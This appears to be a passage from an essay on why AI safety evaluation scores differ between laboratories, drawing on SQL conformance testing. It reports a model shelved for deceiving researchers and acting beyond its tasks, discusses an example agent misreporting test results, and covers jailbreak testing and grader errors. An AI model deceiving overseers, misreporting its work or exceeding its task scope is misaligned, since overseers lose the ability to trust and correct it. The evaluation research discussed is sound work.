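| UK | 0 | no | basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | no | basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | yes | detailed and tuned to the test | 82.7 |

The US changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so the design can't separate their effects. None of the three prompts is a mistake. In SQL's terms, the prompt was implementation-defined, since each team documented its choice.

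The conditions favoured agreement because the tests had answer keys, anyone could download the model, and the experts met every week. Two laboratories that had read only each other's published scores could not have explained the 6.5-point gap on GSM8K.

### The same replies, marked by different people

The institutes' next exercise was more informative about marking than about running a test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore put safety prompts to two open models in ten languages. Institutes from the network then marked the replies in the languages they knew, using a common guide, and compared their marks with a judge model's. Japan and Australia also reran the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing set-ups, but the main findings don't include any effect of that change.

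The judge model and the human annotators disagreed on less than 5% of replies in four of the languages, but on 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. Japan published full counts for 400 replies from each model to one set of prompts, which give these rates:

| | Human annotators | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, unacceptable replies | 20.3% | 10.3% |
| Model 2, unacceptable replies | 7.5% | 2.8% |
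| Model 1, refusals | 38.0% | 16.8% |
| Model 2, refusals | 56.0% | 37.5% |

A laboratory that relied on the judge would also have found Model 2 safer, but for Model 1 it would have reported half the rate of unacceptable replies that human annotators found. The judge and the annotators may disagree more than these figures show, because the Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked. In Kiswahili the judge erred in the opposite direction on refusals, counting more of them than people did. A correction worked out in one language could therefore make the figures less accurate in another.

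Human reviewers also disagreed with each other. When asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement, the model gave similar replies in English and French. The French reviewer thought the reply was detailed enough to act on, but the English reviewer did not. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes a reviewer marked the same reply differently the second time. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the replies.

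The right answer can also depend on where the annotator lives. One of the prompts testing whether a model would help violate copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's team, which marked the Cantonese replies, pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016. Supplying the poem would therefore have been legal under Canadian law.

After this exercise, the network called for more detailed rubrics. It had also agreed on prompts in advance for a separate set of cybersecurity tests. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this avoided much of the reconciliation that the pilot had needed.

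### Agents

Agreement was harder to reach in tests of agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the third exercise, Singapore ran two agents on 156 tasks per language that involved fraud or leaks of private data. One judge model disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. A common cause was that an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The annotators marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while the judge models sometimes marked it as a pass because the agent hadn't finished the task.

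Some tasks had no settled answer. For instance, the institutes debated whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Annotators also differed in how readily they marked a run "not applicable" instead of forcing a pass or fail.

This may have affected the published figures. Canada's chapter gives a 57.1% pass rate for one agent in English, and France's chapter gives 60% for what appears to be the same set of runs. Canada's figure equals 89 passes in 156 tasks, and leaving about eight unmarked runs out of the total would raise it to 60%, though revised marks could also explain the difference. Korea and Singapore later ran a smaller exercise on data leaks, and Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* again mentions differing opinions about a task and its context as a source of inconsistent marks.

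The cybersecurity half of the third exercise had a more controlled design. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office agreed on a baseline for two open models and two sets of hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each puzzle, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each then varied some of the settings. Seah and colleagues pool the runs, so their analysis is more useful for studying the settings than for judging how closely the three organisations' results agreed.

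Most of the changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and neither new prompts nor removing one tool had a significant effect. Higher temperatures lowered Model E's success rate but not Model F's (the closing list of findings swaps the two models). Model F had other settings that restricted its choice of tokens, so the same temperature did not make the two models equally random.

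The computing environment caused more problems. The instructions for one puzzle told the agent to use encrypt.txt when the file was actually named encrypt.py, and four out of ten attempts failed because of it. A keyword search found signs of environment problems in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. A laboratory that had repaired its copy of the puzzles might have reported a higher score, especially for Model F.

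The scoring rule would have affected the scores more than any of the settings. Model F solved 45 of Intercode's 79 puzzles in some attempts but not in others. From the same runs, a laboratory that counted a puzzle as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded would therefore report a score 57 percentage points higher than one that required all ten to succeed. For Model E the difference would be 49 points.

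### OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, they looked for problems such as sycophancy, self-preservation and support for misuse. OpenAI (2025) calls this a joint evaluation, but each company ran its own internal tests, with its own items, software and graders. They shared access to the models and relaxed some external safeguards for each other. The exercise can show whether two companies' tests of similar behaviour lead to similar conclusions, but not whether one test gives the same score at both companies.

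Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests gave consistent results for OpenAI's o3 model. It was among the strongest models in many of OpenAI's tests, and Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that it also behaved most robustly in Anthropic's. The results for the smaller o4-mini were less consistent. In OpenAI's tests, it resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) better than the Claude models did. But *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Anthropic found it more willing than comparable Claude models to cooperate with harmful requests. Both findings could be right, because a model may resist a disguised request in a single message and still cooperate with a harmful project in a longer simulation.

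OpenAI's jailbreak result was also less reliable than it looked. The company asked 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises, and scored the replies with an automatic grader. After reading many of the replies, its staff concluded that grader errors accounted for most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. In one test, a landlord who wanted to keep out families and disabled people asked for a professional way to say so. Claude Sonnet 4 refused bluntly and passed. Claude Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, such as credit and rental history, and the grader marked the reply as a failure. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models.

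The formula probably magnified the errors. OpenAI's main measure looks only at the most harmful tenth of the replies. Suppose that 36 replies out of 1,200 are truly harmful and the grader wrongly flags another 24:

| | Without errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all 1,200 replies marked safe | 97% | 95% |
| Share of the worst 120 marked safe | 70% | 50% |

The source of the prompts could also bias a comparison. One test checked whether models obey a developer's instructions over a user's. People had searched for conversations that made OpenAI's models fail, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to Claude. Claude did well, as expected, since the attackers had not been targeting it. If Anthropic had built a similar test by attacking Claude, OpenAI's models might have had the advantage.

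On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more false statements. Which kind of model does better can depend on the denominator. Suppose that each model gets 100 questions:

| | Declined | Right | Wrong | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 70 | 12 | 18 | 18% | 60% |
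| Bold model | 5 | 45 | 50 | 50% | 53% |

Two laboratories could each use a different one of the last two columns as the "hallucination rate" and rank the models in opposite orders. OpenAI warned readers that it was not attempting exact comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models better.

### Telling the causes apart

A gap between two published scores doesn't reveal its cause, but a second laboratory can often find it if the first one cooperates:

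| Possible cause | How to check | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | repeat the run with nothing changed | short benchmarks in Reuel and colleagues' collection |
| Different model versions | compare exact version names | private versions in developers' MMLU tests |
| Unequal access | send the same prompt by both routes | Claude 2's required format |
| Selective reporting | ask for every result, not only the published one | Gemini Ultra's two MMLU scores |
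| Open choices in the specification | exchange outputs and score them again, then exchange prompts | GSM8K at the three institutes |

Only the last of these is a disagreement that SQL users would recognise. The pilot and the joint exercises are good evidence that it happens, because the teams had the same models and no obvious reason to favour one result. The MMLU comparison is weaker evidence, since access, versions and selection could each account for some of the gap. Reuel and colleagues' figure of 51.9% mixes all five causes in unknown proportions.

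### When a score triggers a decision

Disagreements over a score matter most when a developer has promised to act at a certain threshold. For example, a safety policy might require stronger security once a model "solves at least 50%" of 40 hacking puzzles. The developer gives the model ten attempts at each puzzle. It solves 10 puzzles in all ten attempts, 12 in two of the ten, and the other 18 in none. Four of those 18 turn out to have faulty files.

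The policy doesn't say how to combine attempts or what to do about faulty puzzles. Seah and colleagues suggest that testers consider both pass@k, the estimated chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, and the removal of tasks that the environment has spoiled. For a puzzle solved twice in ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − C(8, 5) / C(10, 5), or 0.78. The same 400 attempts then give six scores:

| Rule | All 40 puzzles | Without the 4 faulty ones |
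|---|---|---|
| Average of all attempts | 31% | 34% |
| pass@5 | 48% | **54%** |
| pass@10 | **55%** | **61%** |

The three scores in bold trigger the extra security. A developer could honestly report any of the six scores, so one that wanted to avoid the expense could give a defensible reason for choosing 31%.

The scoring rule should depend on the threat. A hacker can usually try again after a failure and can tell when an attack has worked, so pass@10 reflects the danger better than the average does. The average would be more suitable if the concern were a single unattended run. If the policy names only a percentage, two laboratories can adopt it word for word and make opposite decisions about the same model.

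### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, however, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks.

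Another laboratory could reasonably infer that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch. Holding back a nearly finished product is expensive, so the decision is better evidence of a real standard than a written policy. The laboratory could also learn which behaviours to look for in its own models.

Another company could not infer from the two news reports that its own released models are safer, or that GPT-6.1 Astra would have failed its tests, because the reports do not give the rate of deception, the definition used or the maximum rate allowed. The imaginary agent that repaired the school-report program had a deception rate of 15% under one definition and 6% under another, so two companies that both set the maximum at 10% could make opposite decisions about it. A company that shelves a model may have a worse model than its rivals, or it may use a broader definition, set a lower maximum or search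 more thoroughly.

Another laboratory could find out by running its own tests on the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the 2025 exercise. But they could do that because the models were already public. For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI would have to give another laboratory special access, or at least share the test items, the grading rules and some of the transcripts.

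## Ways to fix the meaning of a score, and what each costs

The three institutes explained a disagreement after the fact by exchanging GSM8K transcripts, but other remedies are meant to prevent disagreements. The SQL community tried several of these remedies decades ago, with mixed results, and AI evaluators are starting to use some of the same ideas.

### What the SQL conformance tests checked

NIST opened a formal testing service for SQL databases in April 1990. Vendors had an incentive to use it because NIST made conformance mandatory for federal purchasing.

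*User's Guide for the SQL Test Suite, Version 6.0* (Plater, Gallagher and colleagues, 1996) describes up to 849 test cases, depending on the programming language. NIST's designers wanted a simple test for every General Rule in the standard. Many of the tests used three small tables with 23 rows in all, so test writers knew exactly what a correct database would return. On the exam table, for example, a request for everyone with a mark above 60 must return Ana and Dan. The test program compared the database's answer with the right one and recorded a pass or fail.

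Some tests needed changes before they would run on a particular product. The vendor listed every change in a file, and the testing laboratory decided whether each one was a legitimate choice or a breach of the standard. For the official run, laboratory staff brought their own copy of the tests.

A product could pass the conformance tests and still be wrong. Plater and colleagues warn vendors not to claim conformance simply because their product passed, and say nobody can build a good database by "fixing the product" until it passes. Many early tests checked only part of the expected result. A product passed if the test program couldn't trigger the error it was supposed to check for. It also passed if two simultaneous transactions froze for 15 minutes where the testers expected them to block each other, because the standard didn't require vendors to prevent such a freeze.

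The tests were also late. NIST's tests for the Entry level of SQL-92 became official in January 1994, and the Intermediate tests came out on 31 December 1996. The validation service closed on 1 July 1997, so vendors had only six months to use the Intermediate tests. This may partly explain why almost all of them were tested only at Entry level.

NIST's *Notice of Termination of Validation Services for Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (1997) explains that the agency wanted to develop tests for new technologies instead of running testing services. NIST gave advance notice so that private laboratories could take over the testing. Four years later, Gorman reported in *Is SQL a Real Standard Anymore?* that no such testing existed.

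### A calibration set for scorers

The AI counterpart of those 849 cases would be a calibration set, a fixed collection of model outputs with agreed marks. Each laboratory would run its scorer on the set and use the scorer only if its marks matched the agreed ones. For the agent that repairs the school-report program, the set might contain 200 messages to the teacher, each with a log of what the agent actually did.

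*MedConsultBench* (2026), a test of AI models in medical consultations, has a procedure for building one. The researchers take 200 cases at random, stratified by medical specialty and by whether the model seemed to succeed. Two board-certified clinicians mark each case independently, with the same rubric as the judge model. The researchers then settle the clinicians' disagreements and compare the judge's marks with the result. For yes-or-no marks they use Cohen's kappa:

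κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is useful because raw agreement can make a worthless judge look good. Suppose that 30 of the 200 messages are deceptive:

| Judge | Deceptive messages flagged | Honest messages flagged | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 30 | 10 of 170 | 90% | 0.61 |
| B, which never flags anything | 0 of 30 | 0 of 170 | 85% | 0 |

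Some items need no human markers because the way the researcher made them determines the right mark. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of AI personalisation, tested seven judge models on four such answers. A word-for-word copy of the correct answer should get the full 5 points, and a paraphrase should get about the same. The first sentence of the correct answer alone should get less. The correct answer with generic padding should get 5, with no bonus for length. These items resemble NIST's tests with known rows, though four items can catch only the crudest faults.

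The marks on real outputs are harder to settle. If two laboratories still disagree about a message after discussing it, they can refine the definition of deception until it covers the case. Otherwise they can keep the message in the set and accept either mark, as an SQL test must accept nulls at either end of a sorted list. Leaving out every disputed message would be a mistake, because the set would certify scorers only on easy messages.

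They also need a pass mark. NIST issued a certificate only to products that passed every required test, which would be far too strict for a judge model. A judge that is right 99% of the time has only a 13% chance of marking 200 independent items without an error. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, instead tests whether the judge differs from a reference grade by more than human graders do. If three reviewers miss the reference by an average of 2, 3 and 6 points and the judge misses it by 4, the judge does at least as well as one of the reviewers. This standard is realistic, but lenient where human graders disagree widely.

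Even a small calibration set can be worth having. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay graders, found that two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. This can happen because correlation shows whether graders put essays in a similar order, and a harsh grader can order them the same way as a generous one. Calibrating on 30 to 100 human-marked essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove. Averaging repeated scores from the same model made them steadier but no more accurate.

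Existing calibration sets mostly serve one study each. *SGHA* (2026), a study of how well AI finds research problems, comes slightly closer to a shared test. It checked whether five judges from five companies applied the same rubric in the intended direction on the same examples, with no judge-specific tuning. That check could miss a judge that was harsher than the rest. The international institutes that marked replies in ten languages already have much of the raw material for a shared calibration set.

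The main drawback is the human time required. If two people each spend five minutes on each of 200 messages, the marking takes about 33 hours, plus the time to resolve disagreements. They would also have to repeat some of it, because a judge's error rates can change when a new model writes differently. Laboratories that define deception differently would need separate sets of marked messages.

### Formal semantics

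Another remedy is to replace the prose of a specification with mathematics. Guagliardo and Libkin have done this for a large part of SQL, and their version allows tables to contain both nulls and repeated rows. Earlier attempts assumed that tables lack at least one of these, which is rarely true in practice.

One way to fix the meaning of a SQL query is to define a function that takes the query, a database and a flag, *x*, and returns the result. The flag is 1 directly inside EXISTS and 0 elsewhere. It determines the meaning of the asterisk in SELECT *, which becomes the list of column names when *x* = 0 and an arbitrary constant when *x* = 1.

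A reader of a prose specification has to notice the exception for EXISTS and work out how far it applies. In the formal semantics, the definition of EXISTS sets the flag, and other rules reset it. Guagliardo and Libkin describe MySQL by dropping the flag and always using the list of names, so the difference between two products is a single rule.

They checked the definition by generating many random queries and comparing its results with those of PostgreSQL and Oracle. In 2018 they were negotiating with the ISO committee over a formal specification, which would only be a non-binding report accompanying the standard.

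Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Conformance Testing of Relational DBMS Against SQL Specifications*, defined 138 SQL keywords and features as a program in the logic language Prolog and compared its answers with those of real databases. In three months they found 32 problems. The databases' developers confirmed all of them, accepting 19 as bugs and defending the other 13 as design choices.

One bug was in TiDB, a database used for large online systems. The operator `|` combines two whole numbers bit by bit, and −5 | −4 should give −1. TiDB treated the same 64 bits as the positive number 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, so it evaluated "3 is greater than −5 | −4" as false.

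Older testing tools would often miss such errors because they compare a database with itself. One method splits a query into three, covering the rows where a condition is true, false or unknown, and checks that the results add up to the whole. When MySQL returned −0 instead of 0, the parts still added up. In six-hour trials, the best of the older tools found four bugs, while the tool from Liu and colleagues found 16.

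Liu and colleagues trace 22 of the 32 problems to missing or unclear text in the standard. The share is much smaller among SQL's best-known incompatibilities, which suggests that ambiguity is more common in the obscure parts of the language. Most of their cases involve odd calculations that many users will never write, such as arithmetic on a number stored as text.

Writing a definition in mathematics forces people to make every decision, but the 22 cases also show that others may not accept those decisions. Where the standard didn't specify a result, Liu and colleagues' program still had to return something, so they had to decide what the right answer was. Developers agreed with them in 11 of these cases and disagreed in the other 11.

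For AI evaluations, the obvious candidates are the steps that involve no judgement. Let L(*r*) be the list of standalone letters from A to D in a reply *r*. A definition of answer extraction could then be:

- E(*r*) = the last letter in L(*r*), if the list has any letters
- E(*r*) = ⊥, meaning "no answer", if the list is empty

The score is the number of replies for which E(*r*) equals the key, divided by *n*. Whoever writes this definition has to specify whether *n* includes replies with no answer. In the audit of cybersecurity tests, that choice changed the score for one set of answers from 0.2% to 100.0%. Testers could then follow Guagliardo and Libkin's method by generating thousands of random replies, including empty ones and ones with five different letters, and checking whether every framework extracts the same answer from each.

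Similar definitions could cover how prompts are built, how repeated attempts are combined and how the final average is calculated. The model's output is random, but the definitions can take it as given, just as the SQL definition takes the contents of the database as given.

Deception can be only partly defined this way. A program can establish that the log contains a failed test. But a formal definition would have to leave a person or a judge model to decide whether "everything looks good now" amounts to a claim that all the tests passed, because that depends on ordinary language. Most of the disagreement would be about that decision.

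### Reference code and pinned versions

SQL has no reference implementation, an official program whose behaviour counts as correct, but many AI evaluations have something like one because their authors release the code. A laboratory can pin the version by recording exactly which release of each component it used, so that others can run the same ones. This takes little effort and removes many accidental differences in prompts, extraction and formulas.

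But if the code contains a mistake, everyone who pins it gets the same mistake. *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) describes one in the authors' own software for testing AI agents on machine-learning research, which had one part in Python and another in Go. A default value in one part hid the verdict that the other had computed, so the software recorded every failed script as a success. If 70 out of 100 scripts had worked, two laboratories using the same version would both have reported 100.

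Gilda and Gilda found the bug by searching the database, after ordinary software tests and inspection of the output had failed to reveal it. A conformance test in NIST's style might have caught it sooner by running a script that was certain to crash and checking that the final record was marked "fail".

A laboratory also can't pin parts that somebody else controls. Most judge models run on a company's servers, and the company can change or withdraw them. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an upgrade within one model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. One version became unavailable midway through the study because the provider restricted access. The evidence comes from a single hosting platform, and the researchers couldn't separate changes in the model from changes in the software that served it. A laboratory can't separate them either, because it sees only the scores.

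The audit recommends keeping a fixed set of anchor essays and regrading them on a schedule. With 20 essays, this check caught four of the five shifts. If the old version gave the anchors an average of 620 points and the new one 700, a laboratory can subtract 80 from the new scores before comparing them with old ones. This correction assumes that the upgrade raised the scores of good and bad essays equally, which the laboratory should check.

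Formats change too. Gilda and Gilda revised the layout of their result files 13 times in five weeks, usually because an analysis needed a field they hadn't recorded. They recommend numbering the versions of a format from the first day, so that a program doesn't compare files that mean different things.

They argue more generally that a score is a claim that holds only for a limited time, because test questions leak into training data, and the models and their uses change. They want each score labeled with how strong the evidence is, what the score applies to, and when it expires. A rating by crowd workers might last for weeks and a controlled human study for months. An expired score would count as uncertain rather than false until somebody ran the test again.

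Another proposed fix is for evaluators to declare how they combine scores. A model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factual accuracy, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence has an average of 0.79, which hides its weak factual accuracy. Its minimum is 0.41. On a HELM leaderboard of 54 models and ten tests, none of the five best models by average was among the five best by minimum.

That result partly reflects the choice of tests. The leaderboard includes a translation test on which even good models score low, so ranking models by their lowest score can largely mean ranking them by translation. Declaring the rule is still sensible and takes only a sentence. Expiry dates are harder to defend in detail, because Gilda and Gilda don't measure how quickly scores go out of date. They also concede that a team could rerun an old test just to get a new date, and that their evidence about software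 comes from one system.

### Fixed rules with an audit

Releasing code doesn't oblige anyone to use it, as the three versions of MMLU showed in 2023. MLPerf, a family of benchmarks for the speed of AI computer systems, adds rules and enforcement. In its closed division, entrants must run a model equivalent to the official one and reach a required accuracy, often 99% of the reference model's. At that threshold, if the reference model gets 80% of the answers right, an entrant must get at least 79.2%. In the open division, entrants may change the model. Entrants review each other's results before publication, and some systems are also audited.

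In the SQL precedent, vendors had to list their changes to NIST's tests in a file. Both schemes give entrants some freedom because they need it, but someone else decides whether a change is allowed.

An AI evaluation could have the same two divisions. In a closed division, every laboratory would use the same prompts, scaffold, computing limits and scorer. In an open division, developers could use their own scaffold if they disclosed it. Readers could then compare models on equal terms and also see each model's best result, without anyone having to test every model with every scaffold. Reviewers would need to see the transcripts, because otherwise a laboratory that lost some replies to a short output limit would appear to have followed the rules.

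Fixing the meaning of a score is easier for MLPerf than for most safety evaluations, however, because MLPerf measures speed, in units that nobody disputes. An audit of a deception test could establish that two companies had used the same judge with the same prompt, but not that the judge applied a good definition of deception. It would also require the competitors, or an auditor they both trusted, to read transcripts that might contain dangerous information.

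### One organisation that tests everyone

If a single organisation runs every test, there are no separate implementations to reconcile. NIST has begun to do this with its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Its road map of 24 July (NIST, 2026) describes a neutral service that tests models on data it keeps secret. Outside organisations can supply data and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST provides the metrics and scoring, and publishes each result with a measure of its uncertainty.

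NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests. In each one, the model receives images and text and replies in text:

| Task | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons | 641 | mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events | 3,000 | detection cost function |

The last metric shows what a central tester decides on everyone's behalf. A detection cost function weighs missed events against false alarms, and usually has this form:

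cost = *C* × *P* × miss rate + (1 − *P*) × false-alarm rate

Here *P* is the share of images that show an event, and *C* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose that *P* is 10%. System X misses 10% of events and raises false alarms on 5% of ordinary images, while System Y misses 2% and raises false alarms on 30%:

| Cost of a miss | System X | System Y | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
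| 10 false alarms | 0.145 | 0.290 | X |
| 50 false alarms | 0.545 | 0.370 | Y |

Two laboratories that use different values of *C* could rank the systems in opposite orders. A single tester would use one value and produce one ranking, but a fire service that considers a miss 50 times worse than a false alarm would still want to know which value the tester had chosen.

AITE also makes selective reporting harder, because NIST posts the results of every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it. But the programme is small and voluntary. It launched with results from one example model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests in later phases. NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new tasks. None of the three tests measures deception or harm, so NIST hasn't yet had to choose a contested definition for AITE.

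A central tester can also be opaque. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House had not disclosed the framework document, the metrics or a starting date. Keeping test questions secret protects the test, but if the metric is secret too, outsiders can't tell what a score means.

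### Old protocols, trained models and bad fits

All of these remedies hold something fixed, and a fixed protocol becomes outdated. AI models change much faster than databases did. SQL-92's Intermediate tests took four years to arrive, which would be long enough for several generations of models. For example, a benchmark written for models that answer immediately may have an output limit that cuts off a model that reasons first.

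The usual fix is to publish a new version of the evaluation. To keep old scores useful, the organisers can run both versions on the same few models and measure how much the scores change. This costs extra, and it gets harder as companies withdraw their old models.

Developers can also train their models to do well on a fixed test. NIST warned database vendors about fixing a product until it passed, and the warning applies at least as much to AI, where a developer may train on the test questions by accident. AITE's secret data should prevent that, but a developer can still train a model on similar tasks. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding faulty questions, and teams that could inspect Terminal-Bench and the institutes' hacking puzzles found quite a few.

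Calibration sets for scorers are less exposed to this problem. Training on them doesn't directly help a model under test, although the maker of a judge model might train it on them. Keeping part of the set secret and replacing some items each year would help.

The hardest objection is that a single protocol may suit some models badly. Claude Opus 4.5 did much worse on CORE-Bench with the standard scaffold than with Claude Code, and a closed division would have recorded only the lower score. An open division helps if the developer enters it. But a poor fit matters less in scoring than in running the test. A laboratory can give each model a prompt or scaffold that suits it and still mark all the answers the same way, as the international network of institutes recommends. If a laboratory can fix only one part of an evaluation, the scorer seems the best choice.

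### Who has a reason to adopt them

| Remedy | Main cost | Who has most reason to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration set | human marking, repeated as models change | evaluators whose scores depend on judge models |
| Formal definition of scoring | expert time | makers of evaluation frameworks |
| Reference code with pinned versions | upkeep | authors of benchmarks |
| Closed division with an audit | reviewers, and access to transcripts | developers who distrust rivals' scores |
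| Central tester | staff, secure computers and secret data | governments, large buyers and small developers |

Benchmark and framework authors can adopt the easier remedies without anyone's permission. Audits and central testing depend on developers taking part, and a developer that expects a poor result has a reason to decline.

SQL vendors paid NIST for the tests, usually to qualify for a government contract, according to Route Fifty's *NIST draws fire to plans to halt testing* (1996). Gorman compares this to the testing of electrical goods, where manufacturers pay an independent laboratory because shops and insurers insist on it. He also describes a model in which consumers pay, for example by subscribing to a magazine that reviews washing machines. He found neither kind of testing for SQL after NIST stopped its tests.

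In February 1997 IBM, Informix, Oracle and Sybase, which put their combined market share at over 85%, asked NIST to continue its testing programme. A year earlier, Gorman had accused the two largest vendors of keeping quiet while the programme closed. Wills, Saranga and colleagues (1997), in *The Role of NIST in SQL Standardization*, argue that buyers trust a neutral tester more than a vendor's word, and that without common tests agencies might write their requirements from one vendor's brochures. The four companies may also have been comfortable with a programme that seldom tested them above Entry level. Still, their request is evidence that large companies can want an independent test, even one that limits what they can claim.

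AI developers could have similar motives, since a trusted score is worth more to them than one that customers doubt. But so far no buyer has insisted on one, and both AITE and the White House framework are voluntary. A government could make a published, audited result a condition of its AI contracts, as the US did for databases, though a developer with enough other customers could forgo those contracts.

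Someone would also have to keep paying for the testing. Gorman cites a NIST-commissioned study that credited the SQL testing programme with saving about $35 million at a cost of about $600,000. NIST closed the service anyway. The savings presumably went to the many agencies and companies that bought databases, while the cost came out of NIST's shrinking budget. Gorman had estimated that each new test would cost $4,000 and take two weeks, so agencies that wanted 300 tests of their own would have to spend $1.2 million.
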